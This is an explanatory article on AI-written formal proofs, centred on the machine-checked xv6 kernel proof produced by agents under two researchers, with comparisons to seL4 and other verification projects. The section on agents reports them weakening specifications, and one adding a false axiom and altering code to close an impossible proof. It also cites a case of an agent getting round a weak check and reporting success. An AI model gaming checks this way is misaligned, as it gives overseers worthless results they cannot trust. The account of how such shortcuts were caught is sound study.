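| `seccomp xx` | Anything | As specified |
| `echo xx > /sh` | Anything | Anything |

`seccomp` runs an unverified program, here `xx`, in a sandbox that Kaashoek and Zeldovich added to xv6. The sandbox blocks six system calls, including those that open files, delete files or kill other processes. `xx` can still write to the console, so it could print a fake shell prompt and imitate the shell. It can change only files that were already open when it started, so the machine behaves as specified again after a restart.

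The last command overwrites the shell's program file, and the damaged shell is still on the disk after a restart. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the console, but the kernel's invariants still hold. The file system stays consistent, and programs cannot write to kernel memory and can enter the kernel only through its trap handler.

### The model of the machine

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used, for the processor cores, the formal definition of RISC-V adopted by RISC-V International, the body responsible for the standard. The definition is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, and a tool translates it into Rocq.

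The definition breaks each instruction into smaller steps. To load a number from memory, the core looks up the instruction's address in the page table, fetches the instruction and decodes it. It then looks up the number's address and reads the number. The core keeps recent page-table lookups in a small cache, the TLB, which the kernel has to clear at the right times.

The Sail definition covers only a single core, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, serial ports, an interrupt controller, a disk controller and the power supply, all running concurrently. One core can change a page table while another is reading it, and the disk can write to memory by DMA between any two steps of an instruction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich know of no earlier machine-checked kernel proof that includes such a disk running alongside the processor.

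Memory is more complicated than a table of current values, because real cores delay their writes and reorder their reads. The model therefore records every write in a log. When xv6 starts, for example, core 0 sets up the kernel's data and then sets a flag, `started`, for which the other cores are waiting:

```
position 1:   core 0 writes   table = ready
position 2:   core 0 writes   started = 1
```

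Each core has a timestamp, a position in the log. When a core reads an address, it may get the value as of any position from its timestamp onwards, though it always sees its own writes and never goes back to an older value of the same address. Suppose core 1 has timestamp 0. It reads `started` as of position 2 and gets 1. It then reads `table` as of position 0 and gets the value from before core 0 set it up.

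A fence is an instruction that enforces the order of memory accesses. If core 1 executes the right kind of fence between the two reads, its timestamp rises to 2, and it must read the finished table. A kernel without that fence could fail in rare cases, and nobody could prove it correct in this model.

When the power goes off, the cores stop and memory loses its contents, but the disk keeps its data. The disk writes each 512-byte sector either completely or not at all. A larger write may be cut off between sectors.

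### Proving a lock, one instruction at a time

No proof could go through all the orders in which these components might act. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a framework called MachCSL, which lets them reason about one core at a time. It uses concurrent separation logic, a logic for parallel programs in which each proof owns the part of the machine it reasons about. Their example is a function that several cores may run at once:

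```c
void f(void) {
  acquire(&lk);
  count++;
  release(&lk);
}
```

The compiler may turn `count++` into three instructions, which load the number, add one and store the result. Without the lock, two cores could both load 7 and store 8, so one increment would be lost.

A simple `acquire` writes 1 into the lock and looks at what was there before. If it finds 0, the lock was free and now belongs to this core. If it finds 1, another core has the lock, so it tries again. The compiled code is:

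```
acquire: li       a4, 1          ; a4 = 1
again:   mv       a5, a4         ; a5 = 1
         amoswap  a5, a5, (a0)   ; swap a5 with the lock word
         sext.w   a5, a5         ; extend the old value to 64 bits
         bnez     a5, again      ; if it was not 0, try again
         ret
```

Register a0 contains the lock's address, and `amoswap` does its read and its write as one indivisible step.

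In the logic, `count ↦ 7` means that `count` contains 7 and that no other proof owns `count`. Register ownership works the same way. The rule for each instruction requires ownership of everything the instruction changes, so a proof that owns `count` can ignore the other cores during the three instructions of `count++`.

No single core can own the lock word, because every core has to be able to change it. It belongs to an invariant, which is true at every moment:

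```
either   the lock word is 0, and the invariant also owns count
or       the lock word is 1
```

A proof may open an invariant for a single indivisible step, provided that the invariant holds again at the end of the step. When core 1 executes `amoswap`, there are two cases:

- The lock word was 0, so the invariant owned `count`. The word is now 1, and the invariant no longer needs to own `count`. Core 1's proof takes it.
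- The lock word was 1 and is still 1. Core 1's proof gains nothing, and the code goes round the loop again.

So `acquire` can return only when core 1's proof owns `count`. Core 1 releases the lock by storing 0 in the lock word. The first line of the invariant then applies again, so core 1's proof has to give `count` back.

If a programmer forgot to call `acquire`, the proof would get stuck at the first access to `count`, because it would not have ownership of `count`. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one of the real bugs this way. When xv6 clears a dead process's record, it erases the field that identifies the parent. The code held the process's own lock at that point, but a different lock protects the parent fields, so the proof did not have the ownership needed for the write.

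This account assumes that every core sees the latest writes. In the full model, the proof must also show that core 2 sees what core 1 wrote before releasing the lock. An atomic instruction such as `amoswap` moves a core's timestamp to the end of the log, so if core 2 finds the lock free, its timestamp is late enough for it to see everything that core 1 wrote while holding the lock.

### "It is safe to keep running"

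A function's specification usually states what must be true when the function is called and what will be true when it returns. But a processor executes one instruction after another until the power goes off, without distinguishing functions or returns from other code, and an interrupt can make it jump to different code at any time.

Every specification in MachCSL therefore ends with the same conclusion, that it is safe to keep running from here. "Safe" means that the machine will maintain all the invariants and never do anything that the model leaves undefined. Slightly simplified, the specification of `acquire` is:

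```
if     the core is at acquire, with the lock's address in a0
       and a return address r in ra,
and    the proof owns registers a4 and a5,
and    it is safe to keep running from r while also owning count,
then   it is safe to keep running from here.
```

Whoever proves the calling function has to establish the third condition. The proof of `acquire` then works through its instructions. The rule for `li` says that running from `li` is safe if running from the next instruction with 1 in a4 is safe. The later instructions have similar rules. The final `ret` jumps to r, and the third condition covers everything after that.

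If the lock never becomes free, `acquire` loops forever. That counts as safe too, because the loop never breaks an invariant.

This form also suits the switch from one process to another. When the kernel suspends a process, it saves the process's registers in memory. The proof stores alongside them a statement that any core that loads these registers can safely keep running from the saved address. A different core can then resume the process, and the proof for that core doesn't depend on what the process was doing.

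Since the proof is about the binary, it also has to justify whatever the compiler did. For example, xv6 divides the distance between two addresses by 360, the size in bytes of a process record. gcc avoids the slow division instruction by shifting the distance right by three bits, which divides it by 8, and then multiplying by the constant 0x4fa4fa4fa4fa4fa5.

The trick works because 360 is 8 × 45, and 45 times this constant leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴, where 64-bit numbers wrap around. Similarly, if numbers wrapped around at 16, 3 × 11 = 33 would become 1, so multiplying by 11 would divide any multiple of 3 by 3. For example, 9 × 11 = 99 would become 3. The proof had to establish this arithmetic for gcc's constant and show that the distance is always a multiple of 360.

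### From single functions to the whole machine

The proof of each function assumes that the functions it calls meet their specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then replace these assumptions with proofs, until they reach the first instruction the processor executes after power-on. AI agents wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

An interrupt can arrive between almost any two instructions, and its handler may let another process run. The proof accounts for this in the rule for each instruction rather than in every function. Each rule includes the resources that the handler needs, such as free stack space, and allows for any number of interrupts, so most of the proofs need no separate steps for them.

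The proof treats devices the same way as code. To read from the disk, the kernel puts a request in memory, and the disk controller later copies the data into a buffer by DMA. While the request is pending, an invariant shared with the disk owns the buffer, so the proof doesn't allow the kernel to access it. When the disk finishes, ownership returns to the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to prove that the modelled disk follows these ownership rules.

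A final theorem, called adequacy, shows that if the separate proofs follow the rules of the logic, the invariants hold in the machine model under every possible interleaving of cores, devices and power failures. Applying the theorem requires dividing the machine's initial state among the invariants so that no part belongs to more than one.

That requirement exposed another bug. xv6 had two ways of sending characters to the console, one for programs and one for the kernel's own messages. Each checked that the serial port's queue had room before adding a character, and each had a proof. But both proofs assumed sole ownership of the queue, so they could not be combined. On a real machine, both routes could pass the check when only one place was left, then both add a character and overflow the queue. The fix was to protect the queue with a single lock.

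### Hostile programs and power failures

The kernel must stay safe whatever programs it runs, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a theorem about user mode that holds whatever the registers and the program's memory contain. The proof covers any bytes the core might fetch as its next instruction, and everything that instruction could do. In each case, either the core stays in user mode and the theorem's assumptions still hold, or it jumps to the kernel's trap handler. The proof of the program owns all the memory that the program can write, so none of that memory can belong to the kernel.

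The proof at first assumed that a core running a program is always awake. It failed because RISC-V has an instruction that lets an ordinary program put its core to sleep. The sleep turned out to be harmless, since the next timer interrupt wakes the core and returns control to the kernel.

A power failure destroys everything in memory, including whatever the running code owned, so an invariant that survives restarts owns the contents of the disk. Deleting a file takes several writes to different blocks, and a power failure between them could leave the disk inconsistent. xv6 first writes the new blocks to a separate area, the log, and then writes a header that lists them. After a failure, it reads the header and copies any listed blocks to their proper places.

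The code is correct only if the header is written completely or not at all. An xv6 block consists of two sectors, and the power might fail after the disk has written only one of them. But the header occupies only the first 124 bytes of its block, so it fits in one sector. In the proof, the file system changes from its old state to the new one when that sector reaches the disk.

For the console theorem, Kaashoek and Zeldovich also verified `init`, the shell and the commands as separate programs. A further invariant connects them by requiring that the program files are the original ones and that the console output so far is legal. The right to use the console passes from `init` to the shell and from the shell to `echo`, and returns when `echo` exits.

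This invariant would become false if the user overwrote the shell, so each of its claims has the form "either this holds, or the user has typed something outside the permitted commands". Once the second condition becomes true, it stays true, and the programs' proofs need not establish anything more about the console. The kernel's invariants have no such exception, so they hold whatever the user types.

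### Eleven bugs

The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in `grep`. Two of the kernel bugs were the unprotected parent field and the overflowing console queue described above. Another was a race between two processes that could lose an inode, the file system's record of a file. An inode contains the file's type and the number of names the file has. The kernel keeps a copy of the inode in memory, with a count of the copy's users.

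Suppose process P1 gives up the last use of a deleted file whose inode is number 7, while process P2 creates a new file:

| Step | What happens | Users of inode 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 marks inode 7 as free on disk and releases its lock | 1 |
| 2 | P2 finds inode 7 free and takes it for its new file | 2 |
| 3 | P2 deletes the new file, but does not free the inode because P1 still counts as a user | 1 |
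| 4 | P1 lowers the count | 0 |

Inode 7 is now marked as in use, although it has no name and no users. Nothing will free it until the next restart. The window between steps 1 and 4 is very short, so a test would rarely hit it.

The bug was found because nobody could complete the proof of the function that allocates inodes. That function requires that no other process can interfere with an inode it has just allocated, but another process could. In the corrected code, P1 first lowers the count, then marks the inode as free. Kaashoek and Zeldovich initially doubted this fix because it refers to the inode only by its number, which no other file system code does. They added it to the official version of xv6 after proving the kernel correct with it.

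The other bug concerns the instruction cache, where a core keeps copies of recently used instructions. RISC-V does not require this cache to reflect changes to memory. If program A exits and the kernel loads program B into the page that held A's code, a core that still has A's instructions in its cache could execute them instead of B's.

The model represents this by giving each core a second timestamp that applies only to fetching instructions. A core may fetch an instruction as it was at any log position from that timestamp onwards, so it may get A's old code. The instruction `fence.i` moves the timestamp forward. xv6 did not use it until Kaashoek and Zeldovich added it to the code that returns from the kernel to a program. Putting it there also covers a program that moves to another core, whose cache may be out of date too.

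Developers had tested xv6 only on the emulator QEMU. In Kaashoek and Zeldovich's tests, QEMU did not show this behaviour, but a real RISC-V board did. The first version of their paper, from September 2026, used a model without such a cache. A kernel that lacked the fence could still satisfy the theorem in that model, so the proof could reveal the bug only after they made the model more realistic.

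The remaining seven bugs were:

| Part of xv6 | Mistake | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Directories | A process could go on using a directory after its deletion | The kernel panics |
| File names | The count of a file's names could overflow | The kernel panics when someone deletes a name |
| Scheduler | It could turn interrupts on between looking for work and going to sleep | It sleeps although a process is ready |
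| File writes | After a partly failed write, it did not log the part that had succeeded | The file first shows the new data, then the old |
| Start-up code | It relied on a page-table setting that QEMU turns on by default | The kernel gets traps it cannot handle on hardware that follows the standard |
| `kill(0)` | It marked an unused process record as killed | A later process dies as soon as it starts |
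| `grep` | It took a line of 1,023 bytes or more for the end of the file | The search stops without warning |

Some of these bugs did not break any kernel invariant. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the `kill(0)` bug, for instance, when they had to write down what the call does and found the answer surprising.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not guarantee that xv6 makes progress, so a machine that stopped responding would not violate it. The rule for `acquire` requires the kernel to take its locks in a fixed order, which in practice prevents two cores from waiting forever for each other's spinlocks, but the final theorem does not include this guarantee. The kernel can also panic when it runs out of some resources, such as space for inodes in memory.

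The theorem also does not establish non-interference. After `seccomp xx`, any output is legal, including another program's passwords. The sandbox theorem shows that files are protected against changes, but not that `xx` is unable to learn secrets through the kernel. seL4's proofs include a guarantee of confidentiality between programs, which xv6's lack.

The memory model is also stricter than the RISC-V standard. In the model, other cores may read old values, but each core's writes enter the log in the order the core made them. The standard's default rules let a core's writes to different addresses become visible to other cores out of order. Under those rules, other cores could see core 0's `started = 1` before the table it marks as ready, unless core 0 executed a fence between the two writes.

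Manufacturers can promise a stricter ordering, total store order, through an optional extension called Ztso. The model allows every reordering of memory accesses that total store order permits. On a chip that follows only the default rules, xv6 might need fences that the proof does not require. It may already contain them, since its `release` function has a fence that orders earlier writes before the lock is freed, but nobody has proved that the existing fences are enough.

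## Proofs written by AI agents

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had agents write the xv6 proof in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a language model edit files and run programs. They designed the framework themselves, set the goals and decided what the main theorem should state. The project took 102 days, starting when MachCSL was only an idea, and the proof grew by an average of more than 15,000 lines a day.

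### How the work was organised

Many agents worked at the same time, each with its own copy of the project's files. Each agent edited specifications and proofs, ran Rocq on them and merged its changes into the shared version. An automated job kept rechecking the whole proof and listed the axioms (statements that Rocq accepts without proof) on which the main theorem depends.

The shared files included design notes, lists of unfinished projects and records of approaches that had failed, so a new agent could read what earlier ones had learned. Each kernel function F had four files of its own:

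| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `SpecF.v` | What F must do |
| `CodeF.v` | Facts about F's machine instructions, mostly generated by a script |
| `ProofF.v` | The proof that these instructions meet the specification, assuming that the functions F calls meet theirs |
| `LinkF.v` | The step that replaces those assumptions with proofs |

Early in the project, a single file held everything about a function. Agents would change the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until it guaranteed nothing useful. Using separate files made it clear which ones an agent was supposed to leave alone, and let Rocq check many proofs in parallel. Anthropic separated statements from proofs in a similar way when Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

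Rocq limits the damage when an agent gets a function's specification wrong. If an agent weakens a page allocator's specification so that it no longer guarantees that the allocated page is free, the allocator becomes easier to verify, but any function that writes to the page needs that guarantee, so a proof will fail somewhere. These intermediate specifications don't appear in the main theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich could audit them less carefully than the theorem.

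For large changes, they had Fable, a highly capable model, plan the work and assign well-defined tasks to agents running the less capable Opus or Sonnet. They gave routine jobs, such as speeding up slow proofs, directly to Opus and Sonnet.

### What it cost

The two researchers sent the agents 6,058 prompts, about 60 a day, containing roughly three times as much text as their paper. The agents ran for 2,153 hours in total. Subscriptions cost under $3,000, and renting machines cost extra. These costs leave out the researchers' own time, and few people could have taken their place, since Kaashoek had helped to create xv6.

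A small change to the C code can break proofs about the binary, even for functions that nobody touched, because the compiler may choose different instructions and shift addresses throughout the kernel. Proofs about source code avoid this problem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would want to repair everything after each compilation. Agents finished every repair within several hours, with a median of 35 minutes. The researchers also had the agents write tools to make later repairs easier, for example by referring to addresses by name.

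The agents wrote proofs in a style that people would find tedious. A human prover usually calls a general-purpose tactic, a command that searches for the proof of a whole step. The agents often spelled out the exact argument instead, because Rocq can check it faster and an agent had to wait for Rocq after every attempt. One agent profiled Rocq's own code, found operations whose running time grew with the square of their input size, and worked out how to avoid them.

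The researchers have since ported the whole development from Rocq to Lean. During the port, an agent found a bug in the tool that translates the RISC-V definition into Lean. The translated "and" and "or" evaluated both sides even when the first determined the result, so the Lean version could carry out actions that the processor would skip.

### Where the agents needed help

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents "not at all good" at introducing abstractions. In the file system, for instance, the agents wrote every specification in terms of the contents of disk blocks. A specification that a call adds a name to a directory then has to describe which bytes change in which blocks, and any change to the disk format breaks it. The researchers made the agent define inodes, directories and a file system tree, and write the specifications in those terms. The agent could then finish proofs that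 had been too complicated for it.

Agents were also weak at planning proofs about concurrent code. In the lock example, someone has to decide that an invariant owns `count` while the lock is free, and that ownership passes to the code that takes the lock. People had to make most such decisions. Once a function had a clear specification and the invariants were in place, agents were good at writing the proof.

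If the researchers had not fully understood a task when they set it, an agent could go on adding lemmas and cases for days without getting any closer to the goal. This happened with several of the hardest parts:

| Task | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Prove the kernel safe from any user program | Began separate theorems about all possible instructions and memory contents |
| Record which core is running, so that processes can move between cores | Set about rewriting every specification and proof |
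| Use the kernel's real page table in proofs | Added the bits of page-table entries to every specification |
| Prove that the file system survives a power failure | Made each system call prove that recovery would work on its individual writes |

In each case, the researchers stopped the agent, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal, which they could now state after seeing what went wrong. Every task except the second took three attempts. For power failures, they required a strict boundary around the log, so that proofs about system calls don't have to cover half-finished writes.

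Later, when they were unsure of a specification, they would ask an agent to prove it, expecting the attempt to fail. Trying took little effort, and the agent would get stuck at exactly the cases they had overlooked.

Sometimes other agents could help an agent that was stuck. One agent spent about two days revising its plan for the disk buffer cache under the more realistic memory model and found new problems each time. Telling it to step back did not help. The researchers then asked a second agent to study all the failed designs and a third to review the second's conclusions. The plan and a prototype with complete definitions but assumed proofs went back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The original agent then finished the job in about two hours.

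Agents were better at writing new proofs than at changing old ones, and tended to return to the design already in the files. Changing a specification was also slow because many other files depended on it. While proving the theorem about the console, the researchers repeatedly found that a system call's specification was too weak, and each round of strengthening it took about an hour.

### An axiom and an empty theorem

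Two failures were more serious because Rocq would have accepted the result. One agent, working on the function that allocates inodes, did not notice that a race between two processes made the proof impossible. It changed the xv6 code and added an axiom to fill the gap in the proof. A false axiom can be used to prove anything, so such a proof is worthless even if Rocq checks every other step. The researchers discarded this work too and restated the task. Reviewers can catch such shortcuts by reading the automatically generated list of axioms.

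*The Prover Is the Judge*, a July 2026 paper on agents that write verified security software in the language Ada/SPARK, describes a similar case, in which an agent got round a weak check and reported success. Agents will exploit gaps in the checking, so people have to decide which files and rules the agents may change.

The other failure was in the theorem that the file system survives power failures. Near the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished and to archive the project notes. The agent replied that the crash-safety project was incomplete. The theorem assumed that after every restart the disk held a fresh copy of the original image, rather than whatever was on it when the power failed, so a kernel that destroyed every file during a power failure would have satisfied the theorem.

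An agent had recorded this problem in the project's design document, among many less important details, and the researchers had not read the whole document. Rocq accepted the proof because it was valid for the theorem as stated. The researchers corrected the assumption and proved the theorem they had intended. They also regularly replaced an agent at a natural stopping point with a new one, which had to read the notes and explain the state of the project to them. This often exposed assumptions that the previous agent had never mentioned.

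### Proving seL4's theorems again

The agents on the xv6 project had to work in a new framework, with specifications that kept changing. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a narrower task. They took theorems that the seL4 team had already proved, removed the proofs, and had their system find new ones.

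One of these theorems states that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers before the kernel swaps two capabilities, it contains none afterwards. The human-written proof has three short lines, which expand the definition of a swap into simpler operations and then apply facts already proved about those operations.

To find such a proof, the system builds a tree of possible steps:

1. A language model looks at what remains to be proved and suggests several next steps.
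2. Isabelle tries each step. If one fails, a set of rules tries to repair it.
3. Two other tools search for counterexamples to the new goals. A goal with a counterexample is false, so the system abandons that branch.
4. The system ranks the remaining branches using the probabilities that the model gave to its suggestions, and continues from the best one.
5. If the search gets stuck, a tool called Sledgehammer looks through the library for useful facts and tries to finish the proof.

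He and colleagues trained small models, with 1.7 or 7 billion parameters, on steps from existing proofs. The resulting system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark, where an earlier project had proved 88 out of 1,077. When an expert worked with the system in a test, it reduced the expert's proof-writing by 79.8% on average.

People had already done much of the difficult work for this benchmark by writing the specifications, stating the theorems and building a library of lemmas and tactics suited to seL4. The percentage of theorems proved is also a poor measure of the share of labour saved, because many theorems in a project like seL4 have very short proofs and a few have very long ones.

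He and colleagues also gave the swapping theorem to two general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Both failed, even after several rounds of error messages. They misused seL4's tactics and cited lemmas that did not exist. These models date from late 2025 and ran for only about a minute before answering. The xv6 agents used newer models and could search the project's files and run Rocq for hours, so this failure is weak evidence about what general models can do in late 2026.

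### From fuzz tests to proofs about 123 libraries

The other large AI-written proofs of 2026 cover libraries and ordinary programs. They assume that the kernel responds correctly to system calls, which the xv6 proof has to establish.

The largest of these projects started from fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes random data to a library to see whether it crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously on open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and the verification firm Theorem turned these tests into theorems. Zeldovich is a co-author.

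A fuzz test tries many inputs, but the corresponding theorem guarantees that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 tests of 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), more than a hundred times the length of the xv6 proof.

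OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The xv6 development has about 180 lines per kernel instruction, although that count includes the framework and the proofs of the user programs. Some difference is expected, because a statement that a program never crashes is much weaker than a full description of what a kernel does.

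A tool converted each library's existing tests into specifications, so people had little to write. The theorems therefore cover only what the developers had chosen to test. If no test calls a function, no theorem covers it, and an image library that decoded every picture in the wrong colours could still pass. Even so, the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and Claude prepared fixes.

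Claude also proved a stronger result, that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. The proof does not cover how Linux keeps programs apart.

The 239 theorems apply to RISC-V binaries that use musl, a small version of the standard C library. Most people run the same libraries on x86 or Arm with a larger version called glibc. They benefit from the bug fixes, but the theorems do not cover the binaries on their machines.

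### A Linux program on x86

A week later, the security company Zellic published a proof about a program closer to what people run. Leip (2026) describes it in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* as the first published proof to cover a 64-bit x86 program built with glibc from start to finish under Linux. Zellic and its partner V12 began in mid-September and wrote the proof in Lean, using AI models guided by experts.

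Much of the difficulty comes before the program's own code begins. glibc first sets up memory and picks the fastest version of certain functions for the processor it finds. On Zellic's machine, glibc's function for comparing text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and uses instructions that handle many bytes at once. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and four jumps. Before it reaches `main`, where the programmer's code starts, a simple C program on x86 executes around ten times as many different instructions as one built with musl on RISC-V.

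The theorem covers every run of the program, including its use of memory, input and output. If a run reaches `main`, it ends as the specification requires. The theorem also allows a run to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but limits what the run may do before then, such as what it may print.

The program must have a single thread and include its libraries in its own file, whereas most Linux programs load glibc separately. The proof also assumes a particular processor model, that requests to the Linux kernel for memory succeed, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Leip presents the release as a research preview, and its main value may be the reusable x86 model rather than this one program.

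### Signal and other cryptographic code

On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of agents that proved properties of code from the messaging app Signal. The company's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) says that the proof covers the core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. This goes beyond a proof about the protocol's design.

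Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million. The binary is a small program built around Signal's library for setting up one-to-one conversations and exchanging messages. The proof does not cover the rest of the library or the phone app.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the agents took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, and only about 1% of the code needed human review. DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and the system proved that each altered version was unsafe. This is a sensible precaution against the kind of empty theorem found in the xv6 project, because a property that excluded nothing would also have held for the faulty versions.

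Cryptographic libraries suit this approach because published standards already define what most of their functions must compute. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. The agents' proofs were wordier than human ones, but only 14 exceeded 500 lines.

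Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, also automated some of the work that people had to do for xv6. Their system, CryptoProver, takes a description of what the library's public functions must do and writes the specifications of the internal functions and the proofs. It produced a new proof of Curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that three people had originally spent five months verifying. The internal functions of such a library mostly calculate a result from their inputs, so their specifications are probably easier to find than invariants for data that eight cores can change at once.

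## Kernel size, proof size and labour compared

Verified kernels are all small, but the lengths of their proofs differ by a factor of more than thirty. The figures for seL4 (Klein and colleagues), Atmosphere (Chen and colleagues) and xv6 (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) are the researchers' own counts of their work. The sizes for CertiKOS and SeKVM are second-hand, from a list in Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). A dash marks a missing figure.

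| Kernel | Lines of code verified | Lines of proof | Labour | Lowest level in the proof | Cores | Main property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kit | 320 (assembly) | – | – | Invented instruction set | 1 | Isolation of tasks |
| Verisoft's kernel | – | – | – | Gates | 1 | Functional correctness |
| seL4 (2009) | 8,500 | 165,000 by hand, 200,000 with generated proofs | 11 person-years, plus 9 on tools | C, later the binary | 1 | Functional correctness, later security |
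| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 95,000 | – | Assembly | Several | Functional correctness |
| Hyperkernel | – | Mostly left to a solver | – | Compiler's intermediate code | 1 | Functional correctness |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 24,000 | – | C and assembly | Several | Protection of virtual machines' data |
| Atmosphere | 6,048 | 20,098, including specifications | 1.5 person-years | Rust | Several, under one lock | Functional correctness |
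| xv6 | 6,657 | 724,667 on the kernel, 1.6 million in all | Two researchers and AI agents, 102 days | Binary | 8 | Kernel invariants and legal console output |

The entries in the proof and labour columns don't all count the same things. Atmosphere's proof total includes 14,300 lines of specification, leaving 5,800 lines of proofs and solver hints. The xv6 kernel figure also includes specifications but leaves out the general framework and the proofs about user programs. seL4's labour figure of 11 person-years excludes work on the tools, while xv6's 102 days include building the framework. Atmosphere's labour figure excludes another person-year spent on drivers, start-up code and other unverified parts.

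### What the seL4 proof cost

Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, nearly all of it spent on the Haskell prototype. The C code took two person-months. Proving functional correctness took about nine times as long as building the kernel:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Reusable libraries, proof tools and language frameworks | 9 |
| The two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
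| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |

People put the work on the seL4 proof at 11 person-years, or 20 if they count building the tools. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six, because they already had the tools and experience. In the 1970s, a team at UCLA spent five person-years on a kernel called Secure Unix and finished only a fifth of the proofs about its code.

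Working from the abstract specification reduced the labour needed to prove later theorems. The integrity proof took seven person-months, about a tenth of what the team thought a direct proof about the C code would have needed. Confidentiality took 3.4 person-years, nearly half of which went on removing open choices from the specification and repairing the proofs that this broke. The comparison with the binary took another two person-years.

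Student projects and a port to x86 uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest, and the proof uncovered 144 more. Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its proof at $362 per line of code. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. Even the highest level does not require a formal link between the design and the code. But most software is not certified to anything like this level, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that verification costs about five times as much as good ordinary engineering.

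### Keeping the proofs up to date

The seL4 proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014. The proofs alone passed 600,000 lines by 2017, and Heiser put them at well over a million in March 2026. Much of this is new theorems and new processors, but the team also has to repair old proofs whenever the kernel changes. The cost varies enormously:

| Change to seL4 | Time to re-prove, for one person |
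|---|---|
| A small optimisation that takes a day to write | 2–3 days |
| A system call that combines several existing calls, also a day's work | About a week |
| A redesign of the scheduler | 9 months |
| Reply capabilities | About a year |
| Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | 1.5–2 years |

Reply capabilities are tokens that let a server answer a caller once. Adding them affected less than 5% of the code, but re-proving took 17% of the effort of the original proof. The kernel creates a reply capability while delivering a message and deletes it straight after use. Before this change, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, so the team had to prove that those conditions held on many new paths. Where they did not hold, the team had to write special-case proofs or change invariants, and a changed invariant must be proved again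 for the whole kernel. The effort of re-proving therefore depends much more on how many invariants a change disturbs than on how much code it affects.

Agents have greatly reduced the work of making small proof repairs. Repairing the xv6 proof for 25 of the kernel's 26 new versions took 39.5 hours of agent time, or 1.8% of the project's total; Kaashoek and Zeldovich could not measure the other repair. The slowest repair took 12.2 hours, after a programmer added a check to the C code and most of the kernel's addresses moved. The kernel changes were mostly bug fixes and other minor edits. Nobody has yet reported how much agent time a change like reply capabilities would take.

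### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

seL4 has about 24 lines of proof per line of code (200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code). The ratio is about 109 for the kernel-specific part of the xv6 proof and 3.3 for Atmosphere. Chen and colleagues present Atmosphere's low ratio as an improvement on seL4 and CertiKOS. Heiser had already called the proof-to-code ratio "a meaningless metric", mainly because it does not measure how much each proof establishes.

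He illustrates this with a function that sorts a list of numbers. A weak specification might require only that the output is in order and has the same length as the input. A function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, would satisfy it. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input would rule that function out, but one that turned 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 would still pass. A full specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each added requirement makes the proof longer and raises the ratio, although the code stays the same.

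The xv6 ratio is high partly because the proof describes what every instruction does to registers and memory. The proofs of the kernel's functions alone come to about 51 lines per instruction. The number of instructions accounts for little of the ratio, since xv6 has only 1.3 instructions per line of source code and the ratio would still be 83 if measured per instruction.

Concurrency adds further to the size of the proof. Defining the kernel's invariants and the ownership of each part of its state takes 146,000 lines, or 22 per line of code, which is nearly the ratio for seL4's entire proof.

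No person had to write the xv6 proof, so nobody had much reason to keep it short. An agent's port of the development to Lean was about half as long and took a fifth of the time to check, so the ratio of proof to code roughly halved without any change to the kernel or the theorems.

### seL4 and xv6, property by property

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | One | Eight |
| Interrupts while the kernel runs | Only at chosen points | At almost any instruction |
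| Page-table lookups and the TLB | Assumes that the kernel manages them correctly | Proved against a model of both |
| Devices that use DMA | Trusted, or confined by hardware | Proved for a disk |
| Start-up and assembly code | Assumed correct | Proved |
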